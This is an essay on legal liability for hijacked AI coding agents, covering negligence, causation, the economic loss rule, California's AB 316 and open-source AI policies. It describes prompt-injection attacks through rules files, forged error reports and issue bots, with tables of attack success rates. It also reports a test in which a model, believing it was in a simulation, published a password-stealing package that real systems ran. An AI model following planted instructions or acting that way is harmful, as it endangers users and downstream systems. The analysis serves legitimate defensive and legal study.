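The ruling left open whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. At that stage, a Georgia court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and dismisses a claim only if it is certain to fail. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. That is possible, but Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, so Delta could argue against the cap if it proves its allegations. No verdict or later ruling on the cap had been reported by early December 2026.

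A deployer suing an agent vendor would need a similar allegation about testing. Evidence that a model sometimes follows planted instructions would probably not be enough, because every vendor's model has had this weakness and the contracts warn of errors. The deployer would have a stronger case if the vendor had skipped an easy, obvious check, such as rerunning a known attack before releasing a new version. The deployer would still have to show that the check would have caught the attack in question.

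### JPMorgan's terms for other people's agents

Companies whose systems an agent uses have also begun to assign losses to the agent's user. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make anyone who deploys an AI agent on the bank's systems responsible for its errors and unintended actions, including when it "exceeds the authority you gave it". The clause does not mention attackers, but a hijacked agent that makes a payment for a stranger has exceeded the authority its user gave it. Users have much more room to dispute responsibility under OpenAI's clause on agents, which covers actions and content "on your behalf", because they could argue that a hijacked agent was acting for someone else.

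JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America have warned customers that they could be liable for their AI agents' mistakes, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting in them, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*.

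The clause cannot remove rights that the law guarantees, and the bank's terms preserve its legal obligations to clients. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from an unauthorised transfer, and a contract cannot waive that protection. However, the Act generally does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access. A bank could argue that this exception covers an agent holding the customer's password, while the customer could answer that the hijacker made the transfer and was never given access. A company whose coding agent can reach its business account could not make that argument, because the Act protects only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes.

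## Testing a negligence claim

A victim who has no contract with the deployer or the agent vendor can still sue them for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm both in fact and in law, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. A hijacking can leave good evidence of a breach, at least when the deployer was careless. The kind of loss is often the greater obstacle, because most malicious code costs businesses money without injuring anyone or damaging property.

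A negligence claim must allege that a person or company was careless, because American law treats an AI system as property with no duties of its own, as Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026).

### Duty of care

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally has a duty to take reasonable care. Physical harm means injury to people or damage to tangible property. If a backdoor made hospital equipment fail and injured a patient, a court would readily find that the deployer who published the code owed the patient a duty. When the loss is purely financial, American courts recognise a duty only in limited circumstances.

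Defendants can also argue that nobody has a general duty to protect strangers from criminals. This defence is strong for a bystander but weaker for a party whose own conduct gave the criminal an opportunity. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole employees' personal data from a medical centre. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer owed its staff a duty because, as they alleged, it had collected the data and stored it without adequate security. A deployer that lets strangers' messages direct an agent gives criminals a similar opportunity. Courts in some other states have refused to recognise a duty like the one in *Dittman*.

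An agent vendor is a step further from downstream users, but it designs the agent to read outside text and to change software that other people will use. A model developer can argue that it supplied a general-purpose component and had no control over the product. This argument suits a developer when a company it doesn't know has built its model into an agent, but it is weak for Anthropic or OpenAI when they also sell the agent.

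### What the defendants could have foreseen

A court judges conduct by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, so the dates of public warnings matter.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes an attack on rules files, which give a coding agent standing instructions about a project. Researchers at the security company Pillar hid instructions in such a file, using characters that a model can read but people cannot see. When they asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added a script from an attacker's site without mentioning it. The attack also worked on GitHub Copilot.

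Pillar had told both companies before publishing, so both knew about hidden instructions months before the Trail of Bits demonstration. Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility, and GitHub replied that users must review Copilot's suggestions. Neither reply binds a court. GitHub had a point, since a user could have seen the added script in the finished page, though not the instruction that caused it. On 1 May GitHub began warning people about hidden characters in files on its site.

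The warning most relevant to Cline came from another security company, Aikido Security. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* showed that strangers could hijack AI agents in automated workflows and make them leak passwords, and reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. By default, the Claude Code tool for these workflows starts only for people who can change the code. Daelman called the setting that removes this restriction "extremely dangerous". *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered the research on 4 December. Seventeen days later, Cline added its issue bot with this restriction removed and gave it shell access, which lets an agent run commands on the machine.

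Courts expect specialists to know what others in their field know, and Cline specializes in coding agents. That would weaken any argument by Cline that a small company need not read every security blog within three weeks.

By June 2026 the danger clearly extended beyond public bug reports. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reported an attack through Sentry, which collects error reports from running applications. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key, and anyone who copies it can submit a false error report. When a developer asks an agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent reads the attacker's commands, which are formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. The security company Tenet found at least 2,388 exposed organisations. Agents ran the commands even when prompted to ignore untrusted data, so a deployer could not reasonably rely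 on such a prompt alone. The same month, *GitInject* (2026) described the underlying problem in build pipelines, where agents read anonymous text while holding the workflow's privileges.

Research presented in August strengthened the case against vendors. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers used a single untrusted issue to compromise workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were running in their own repositories with their own default configurations. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) describes another attack that succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code in a vendor-recommended configuration. A deployer who follows a vendor's recommended settings is much less likely to be careless than one who, like Cline, switches a restriction off.

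In September, Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reported that agents were installing software because vendors' documentation mentioned it, and predicted that attackers would exploit this. Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents installed add-ons, emerged the same month. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to install a particular reviewed version but never checked that the code they received matched it.

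Researchers reported Plugin4Shell in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the flaw became public, and Google retired its affected product instead of repairing it. An ordinary software check could remove the flaw, which was not prompt injection. A vendor that leaves such a flaw open for months therefore has more to explain than one whose model occasionally follows planted instructions.

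### How often attacks succeed

Published attack success rates range from zero to 90%, depending on the type of attack, the safeguards and the number of attempts. The Decoder reports results from a general test of indirect injection by the security firm Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026) cites a figure for coding from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the company's report on how it tested a model. VentureBeat gives results for agents that operate a browser or a computer screen. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of 2025 products that used 314 malicious instructions planted in rules files.

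| Model or product | Attack | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | General indirect injection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | General indirect injection | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | General indirect injection | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
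| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards off | Rate per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, safeguards on | Rate per attempt | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-operating agent, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-operating agent, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
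| Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and others | False error reports | Not stated | 85% | Muncaster |
| Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2025 | Poisoned rules files | 314 different attacks | 41% to 84% | Liu and colleagues |

In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of indirect injection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed directly into a chat better than attacks arriving through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The second kind is what matters for coding agents.

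A low rate can be misleading if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose Fable 5 fails 0.41% of the time on each attempt, and attempts are independent. An attacker with 200 attempts would then succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰, or about 56%. In practice, repetition helps attackers less than this. By the same calculation, attacks on the screen-operating version of Opus 4.6 would have succeeded about 98% of the time within 20 attempts, but their success rate was only 78.6% even after 200. Still, a bot that answers every stranger lets attackers try many times, which a single-attempt rate doesn't account for.

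Tenet's 85% is hard to reconcile with the system cards. This may be partly because Tenet disguised its commands as advice from a tool the developer had told the agent to consult. Tenet may also have tested different models from those in the system cards, but Muncaster names only the agents, not the models behind them. A vendor defending itself with a system card would have to show that the card's tests resembled the attack that succeeded.

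### What care a known weakness requires

A company that knows its model will sometimes follow instructions from unauthorized people has to plan for that, although negligence law does not require perfect safety. Similarly, a court would expect lift makers to fit brakes because they know that cables occasionally fail.

For a model developer, reasonable care means training the model to resist attacks, testing it realistically and telling vendors how often attacks succeed. An agent vendor can choose safe default settings, limit what the agent can reach and make it wait for approval before risky actions. A deployer has to match the agent's permissions to its task. If no affordable precaution makes a particular use acceptably safe, using a language model for that task may itself be careless. That argument would be much stronger against a public bot that can reach publishing credentials than against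 a bot that only labels bug reports.

A vendor cannot escape liability just because all its competitors have the same weakness. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution, and radios were cheap and effective. The case helps a claimant who can identify a similarly cheap and effective precaution against hijacking, such as a safer default, but not one who complains only that the model was imperfect.

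Progress in model training also raises the standard over time. A vendor that kept an older model in its agent after a more resistant one became available at a similar price would have to justify the choice. Warnings in the documentation help the vendor defend against claims by its customers, but they do little to protect downstream users, who never see them.

### The Hand formula applied to an issue bot

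Judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with nobody aboard. Under his test, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to remove shell access from an issue bot like Cline's. The figures below are assumptions to illustrate the method and don't come from Cline's records.

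| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| B, yearly cost of removing shell access, including lost convenience | $5,000 |
| P, yearly probability of a damaging hijacking through the shell | 2% |
| L, total loss to everyone affected | $2 million |

The expected loss is 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000 a year. That is eight times the $5,000 cost of the precaution, so keeping shell access would be careless. The formula would not require the company to remove shell access if the yearly probability were below 0.25%, the point at which P × $2 million equals $5,000.

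P depends on whether anyone attacks and whether the hijacked bot can reach something valuable, as well as on the success rates in the table above. A 2% yearly probability could, for example, combine a 10% chance of a serious attack, a 50% chance that it hijacks the model and a 40% chance that the attacker then gets hold of a publishing token. If a more resistant model cut the chance of hijacking to 5%, P would fall to 0.2% and the expected loss to $4,000, slightly less than the precaution costs. Better training can therefore reduce what a deployer must do to avoid negligence, if the improvement holds up against repeated attacks.

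The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that removing the shell eliminates the risk. Liu and colleagues found that some attacks still worked without direct terminal access, because the agent put malicious commands into source files that a developer later ran. A bot that cannot edit files cannot do this, and adnanthekhan advised Cline to remove the editing tools too. But Daelman describes a test on a private copy of a Google project in which a bot that could run only four commands still leaked test credentials by writing them into an issue. On the assumed figures, removing the shell is worthwhile if it prevents at least $5,000 of the $40,000 expected loss, or one-eighth.

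The loss is the least certain figure. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, rated the overall impact of the unauthorised Cline release as low, partly because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. The actual impact affects how much compensation users could claim, but it matters much less to whether Cline was careless, because the formula uses the loss that could foreseeably have happened. Cline had celebrated five million installations, and $2 million spread across them is only 40 cents each.

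Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and juries normally decide what a reasonable person would have done. The formula still helps identify the facts the two sides have to argue about. It also makes other easy precautions relevant, such as restoring the default limit on who can start the bot or keeping its cache separate from the release process.

### Cline's ignored report and unrevoked token

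The report that adnanthekhan sent on 1 January 2026 gave Cline a specific warning about its own bot, where previously there had been only a general risk. Cline did nothing for 39 days, then removed the bot within 30 minutes of the flaw becoming public, which suggests that acting earlier would have taken little effort. American courts generally do not let a claimant use repairs made after an injury to prove negligence. That rule probably would not help Cline, because Cline removed the bot eight days before the unauthorised release reached users.

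The researcher sent the report through GitHub's private reporting channel and to the security address that Cline published, then tried a developer and the chief executive. Cline might argue that nobody responsible had read the report, but that argument would be weak because the company had invited security reports. Cline later told the researcher that its response time had been "unacceptable". A court could treat this as evidence of carelessness, though a company may apologise for poor service without admitting that it broke the law.

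The failure to revoke the npm token is more debatable, because a reasonable engineer might have trusted the npm page that misled Cline. The anonymous email of 10 February made that trust much harder to defend. Testing the old token directly would probably have been far less trouble than another compromised release. Cline instead relied on having replaced the token, and later acknowledged that it should have investigated more carefully.

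Cline also told adnanthekhan that production releases required a maintainer's approval. This was a precaution for releases made through Cline's own process, but anyone holding the token could bypass that process and publish directly to npm. Plate recommends that projects disable publishing with such tokens, which would have made the missed token useless.

### Showing that the breach caused the harm

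The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach. This is called factual cause, and the breaches of several parties can each meet this test. In a case like the Trail of Bits demonstration, both a missing filter and a careless merge could be necessary for the backdoor to reach users.

In the Cline case, a claimant would do better to rely on Cline's failure to revoke the token than on the bot's permissions. No public evidence proves that the thief got in through the bot, so a claim based on its permissions might fail. But Cline has confirmed that someone used the unrevoked token to publish the release. If Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, the thief could not have used it to publish that release, however they obtained it.

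Causation is harder to prove against a vendor or model developer because a better model would reduce the chance of a hijacking without eliminating it. Suppose a vendor kept using Opus 4.8 when it could have switched to Fable 5, and an attack succeeded. In the coding tests, attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Fable 5. If every attack that defeats Fable 5 would also defeat Opus 4.8, the switch would have stopped about 80% of the successful attacks, which meets the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". In Gray Swan's test, however, the rate fell from 5.5% to 2.8%, so the switch would have stopped only 49%, just short of that standard.

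The choice of benchmark could therefore decide the case if the claimant had no other evidence. Replaying the actual attack many times against both models would be much better evidence than either average, but only an investigator with the complete session log could do it.

### Whether the attacker's crime relieves the others

A defendant whose carelessness contributed to the harm may escape liability if a later act counts as a superseding cause, meaning an act so far outside the risk the defendant created that courts treat it as the sole cause. In older cases, American courts often treated a deliberate crime as a superseding cause. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway spilled petrol and a man struck a match nearby. The court held that the railway would not be liable if he had started the fire on purpose.

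Courts now usually ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Public bots need restrictions because someone might hijack them, so a deployer who left one unrestricted cannot treat the hijacking as an unrelated event. The same reasoning applies to the token, since people revoke leaked credentials to stop thieves from using them. It also applies to vendors and model developers if they carelessly failed to guard against planted instructions.

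Whether the defendant knew of the particular danger can be decisive. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. Britain's House of Lords held that the owner was not liable, partly because nobody had told it that people had been starting fires there. Cline, by contrast, had been warned after 1 January, at least if a court treated an unread report as notice.

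An attacker's crime can still be a superseding cause if it is unrelated to the original carelessness. Suppose a vendor's weak filter lets a stranger's text add a harmless but unnecessary package, and a thief later steals a laptop and uses it to break into the maintainer's account. The weak filter did not create that risk, so the vendor should not be liable for what the thief publishes.

A vendor may also blame its customer. In Cline's case, Anthropic could point out that its workflow tool restricted who could start the bot until Cline switched the restriction off. This is a good argument that Anthropic took reasonable care, but a weaker one that Cline's choice was a superseding cause, because a vendor that offers a dangerous setting can expect some customers to use it. The superseding-cause argument would be much stronger against a deployer that discovered a backdoor and knowingly kept distributing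 it.

### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, American courts reject many negligence claims for purely financial loss. The rule generally limits parties who have a contract to the contract's remedies, so a deployer cannot easily avoid a vendor's liability cap by calling a broken promise negligence. It also prevents one careless act from creating liability to every stranger who loses money as a result.

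California's Supreme Court applied the rule to strangers in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The court held that businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage could not recover lost income in negligence. It worried that courts would have no sensible place to draw the line among everyone who had lost money.

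A poisoned package presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Thousands of companies may have to search their systems, replace passwords and suspend services, and their customers may lose money too. Trent describes an attack reported by Google's security firm Mandiant in September 2026, in which an intruder took over an AI coding session at a software provider. The assistant recommended a poisoned package, and a worm then spread through about 100 internal repositories. Cleaning up such an attack could cost a great deal, but the rule might defeat a negligence claim for that cost unless the company could show property damage.

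English law draws a similar line. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a factory. The factory recovered compensation for the metal spoiled in its furnace, including the lost profit on it, but not for the profit it would have made on later batches while the power was off. Germany's main negligence provision protects interests such as life, health and property, and does not cover financial loss by itself.

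The distinction between property damage and purely financial loss matters when data is deleted. If a court treats wiped files as damaged property, the owner may be able to recover the cost of restoring them and some of the resulting loss, but if it regards data as intangible, the claim looks purely financial. American courts have disagreed on this question. Malicious code that only copies data is even harder to describe as property damage.

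Courts have made exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), California's Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder whose delays had made it lose business, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The builder was working on the restaurant's premises, so the builder could foresee exactly who would be harmed by delays. A supplier that used a coding agent to build software for one known client might be in a similar position, but a maintainer who publishes a package for anyone to download usually is not. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court allowed the employees' claim for financial loss because the duty to protect their data existed independently of any contract.

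Defenders of the rule usually argue that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance. This argument is reasonably convincing for a deployer and its vendor, but less so for a company that depends on hundreds of free packages, because the company has no contract with most of their authors and may not know who they are. Without the rule, however, a single mistake by a volunteer could lead to claims from thousands of companies, most of them much better able than the volunteer to bear the loss.

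### California's AB 316

Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system's autonomy can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they could foresee and how their decisions led to the harm. California no longer allows the most direct version of this defence. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore covers deployers, agent vendors and model developers.

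A negligence claim matters most when there is no attacker to blame. Trent describes one of Anthropic's security tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation and published a package containing code to steal passwords. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. If a victim sued under California law, Anthropic could not defend itself just by saying that the model had chosen to publish the package.

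Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove each element of negligence, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A deployer may argue that a criminal hijacked its agent, because that defence concerns another person's conduct. The law also leaves the economic loss rule and contractual liability caps in place.

The boundary between a forbidden defence and permitted evidence is uncertain. A vendor barred from arguing that "the agent acted on its own" might argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. If courts accept this second argument freely, AB 316 will change little. The argument is already weak for hijacking, because vendors have had public warnings since March 2025 that planted text can make coding agents add malicious code, even if they may be unable to predict the exact command an agent will run.

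### Lawsuits

Public accounts of the Cline release, PromptPwnd and agentjacking mention no lawsuit by a victim. This is weak evidence that none exists, because most of these accounts appeared soon after the events, and some vendors' business contracts send disputes to private arbitration. The known losses from the Cline release may also have been too small to justify suing. A court would be more likely to rule on how much care a coding agent requires if the claimant had suffered a physical injury or had data destroyed than if a business had only paid to clean up its systems.

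## What a human approval counts for

A hijacked agent often needs a person's approval before its code can reach anyone. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, a maintainer had to merge the change, and on a developer's own machine, someone may have to approve a command. Many projects hold a person responsible for whatever an agent produces. Whether that is fair after a hijacking depends on what the person could have noticed.

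### What projects require

Many policies build on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that a contributor makes by adding a "Signed-off-by" line to a change. Linux developers introduced it after SCO Group claimed in the early 2000s that Linux contained SCO's code without permission. According to the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*, the statement is a one-way assertion, not a contract. It covers the right to submit the code, not the code's safety, so an attacker who wrote a backdoor and offered it under the project's licence could sign truthfully.

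Newer policies deal with AI-written code directly.

| Policy | Date | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| DCO, version 1.1 | Copyright dates 2004 and 2006 | "I have the right to submit it under the open source license" |
| NetBSD, an operating system | 2024 | AI-written code "must not be committed without prior written approval" |
| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | January 2026 | "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for their contributions" |
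| Linux kernel | February 2026 | The human submitter is responsible for "Taking full responsibility for the contribution" |
| Zig, a programming language | Ban in force by April 2026, this wording by July | "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose" |

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, dated 10 February 2026 in the kernel's history log, forbids agents from signing off and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code. The review requirement applies to the person who submits a change, not the maintainer who accepts it. When a maintainer's own agent writes the change, the maintainer has both roles.

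The Linux kernel's maintainers decided at a meeting in Prague on 8 October to drop the "Assisted-by" line for AI-assisted changes, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a recent version carried the line, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had defended the line in July as "useful already for many patches", but later supported removing it.

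The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still ask contributors to disclose their tools, so Slashdot's headline goes too far. The maintainers want this information in the cover letter, the message that accompanies a set of changes, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). A reviewer will see it there, but someone investigating a backdoor a year later will have to search old emails because it won't be in the code's history.

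LLVM requires contributors to read everything a model produced before asking anyone else to review it. It also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The final drafting took place in January, when Kleckner (2026) reported in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* that the project's council supported the policy. A similar ban at Cline would have ruled out the bot that answered strangers' issues. The kernel's sign-off rule would not have helped, because the bot did not need to submit a change for anyone to sign.

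Zig's *Code of Conduct* extends its ban to AI translation and spelling corrections. Willison described a drawback of an earlier version. The developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had made their own copy of Zig compile Bun four times faster, but did not offer these AI-assisted changes to Zig because of the ban. QEMU's June 2025 policy was to decline AI-generated contributions to its machine emulator, but a revision proposed by May 2026 would have relaxed it. NetBSD's rule, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*, allows exceptions.

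These projects mostly wrote their policies to address concerns other than hijacking. RedMonk's *generative ai policy landscape in open source* (2026) examined the policies of 70 organisations and grouped their main concerns under quality, copyright and ethics. A rule designed for those concerns can assume that an honest contributor knows what the agent was trying to do, but that assumption no longer holds once a stranger has redirected the agent.

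### The case for a named person

Holding the submitter responsible is simple. Like OWASP's rule, it gives every change an owner, and nobody has to prove which lines a model wrote. It also encourages the submitter, who can read the change with the least effort, to do so. LLVM's developers point out that AI tools shift effort from the person who writes a change to the person who reviews it. Making the submitter read the change first shifts some of that effort back.

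Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks AI needs no special restrictions. In October he compared forbidding it to forbidding compilers, and said that developers should understand their code whatever tools they use. But he accepted in an earlier discussion, quoted in *Zack's Kernel News* (Brown, 2027), that AI can make the result "potentially much more subtle". That concession is important here because a stranger's bug report can give an AI agent a different task, which programmers don't normally have to consider with a compiler.

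### How often reviewers notice

Experiments with planted flaws suggest that reviewers miss a lot, particularly when nobody has told them to look for security problems. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 participants code with a common and easily fixed vulnerability. Most had at least three years of professional experience. Even after the researchers warned them that the code was vulnerable, 60 participants (41%) could not find the flaw.

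*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 150 participants, found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement. Both experiments used ordinary programming mistakes, and a disguised backdoor should be harder to find.

People are not obviously more suspicious of code from a machine than of code from a person. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2024), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Those who used a chat assistant the researchers had poisoned were more likely to include insecure code than those who used a code-completion tool or no tool. The groups were small, but this experiment is the closest of these to the case of a hijacked agent, because the assistant had been set up to work against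 its user.

Experienced developers working on familiar code can be much more demanding. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 such developers, who accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of them reported reading every line of the AI's code. In a larger survey published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, only 48% of developers said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it. These figures don't show how many planted flaws the developers would have caught.

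Adding an AI reviewer may not solve the problem. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) recorded 29 experts reviewing programs with and without an AI-written review to start from. Experts who had the AI review concentrated on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

Real projects sometimes do better than the experiments suggest. In 2020 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel under false names. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid ones. But there were only a few of these changes, and the kernel has far more expert reviewers than most projects.

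### Permission prompts

A permission prompt requires a faster decision, often about a single command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect user would approve 99.9%. The overall rate can't show how many of the dangerous requests users approve, which is what matters. It does show how repetitive the task is, with about 13 approvals for every refusal.

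Many users eventually stop answering approval prompts. In a February 2026 study of its own usage data, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and intervening. This can be a sensible way to supervise a long task, but it gives little protection against a command that does its damage in a second.

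Warnings work when people have reason to take them seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, which were often false alarms, but only about a quarter of those about malware and phishing. A coding agent that asks permission for everything trains its users to approve requests without checking them, including the ones that matter.

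### Changes in generated files

The backdoor in the Trail of Bits demonstration was in the lock file, so reading the code carefully would not have revealed it. Adding one package can change hundreds of lines in a lock file, because that package depends on others. Each entry has a download address and may include a long string of characters for verifying the download. A person cannot tell by looking at the string whether it belongs to the genuine package. GitHub also collapses many generated files when it displays a change, so a reviewer has to click to see them.

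Software is much better at this check than a person. It can reject any package address outside the official registry, or rebuild the lock file from the project's list of requirements and compare the result with the submitted file. A project that relies on a person to do this by eye has chosen a poor safeguard, even if that person is conscientious.

Attackers used similar hiding places before coding agents became common. In 2024, someone who had become a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems, put parts of a backdoor in binary test files. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source repository. The engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor only after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

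### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes the danger of blaming the last person involved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, many people blamed the operators even though a light on the control panel had misled them. The operators thought the light showed that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

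A maintainer can merge a hijacked agent's work without seeing the attacker's instructions, because the GitHub page displays a translation that leaves them out. Merging still makes the maintainer the last human to have handled the backdoor. GitHub's phrase "Copilot proposes; you decide" correctly identifies who approved the merge, but it omits GitHub's control over what that person saw.

The usual reply is that a reviewer is always free to refuse to merge. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) grounds this idea in Promise Theory, which models systems as independent parties that can make promises only about their own behaviour. Under Burgess's "Downstream Principle", a provider can only offer something, so the party that receives it is responsible for accepting it. The kernel's guidelines let maintainers reject tool-generated work outright.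 This freedom has practical value, since a maintainer's refusal stopped the malicious change in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

Refusing to merge is a good answer when something about the change looks wrong or the reviewer doesn't understand it. A volunteer has no obligation to merge a change, and leaving a doubtful one open does very little harm. Refusal is a much weaker answer when the reviewer had no reason for doubt. A maintainer could refuse every change that touches a lock file, but then the project could never update its packages, including those with security flaws.

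The principle also has an implausible implication. If accepting something makes the recipient responsible, a hospital that installs the poisoned package is more responsible than the maintainer, because it is further downstream. Burgess does give the end user "final responsibility" for using the whole chain of services, but also warns against looking for a human scapegoat and accepts that negligence by the provider could shift the blame. Given those qualifications, the approver's right to refuse is relevant but cannot settle who was at fault.

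### When an approval should carry weight

Four questions separate an informed decision from a formality.

| Question | The approval carries more weight if | It carries less weight if |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person see? | The malicious part was visible in the version they approved | It was in hidden text or a collapsed file, or someone added it afterwards |
| Did they have the time and skill to judge it? | They could set their own pace and understood this kind of code | Someone else set the pace, or the check needed a specialist |
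| What warning did they get? | A specific one, such as "this package comes from a new address" | A general notice that AI can make mistakes |
| Could the agent act before they approved? | Nothing ran until they agreed | The agent had already run code or used credentials |

The timing of an approval can be enough to decide whether it caused the harm. NVIDIA's attack on Cursor succeeded before anyone had merged anything, so a later approval could not have caused that harm, though it might have spread it.

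If an approval carries little weight, the next step is to examine whoever controlled the display, the pace of review or the agent's permissions. The test is about fault, so in a negligence claim its answers would help show whether the reviewer took reasonable care, but a court would still have to consider the other elements of negligence.

Suppose a volunteer who runs a small project alone assigns a translation request to an agent, reads the translations that evening and merges the change. The attacker's text was invisible on the page, and GitHub had collapsed the lock file. The volunteer was not rushed and could have opened the file, but had received only general warnings about AI. The agent could not publish anything before the merge. This approval should count for a lot if the translations are wrong, but for very little in assigning responsibility for the backdoor. It would count for much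 more if the volunteer had dismissed an automatic warning about the new address or merged the change without opening it.

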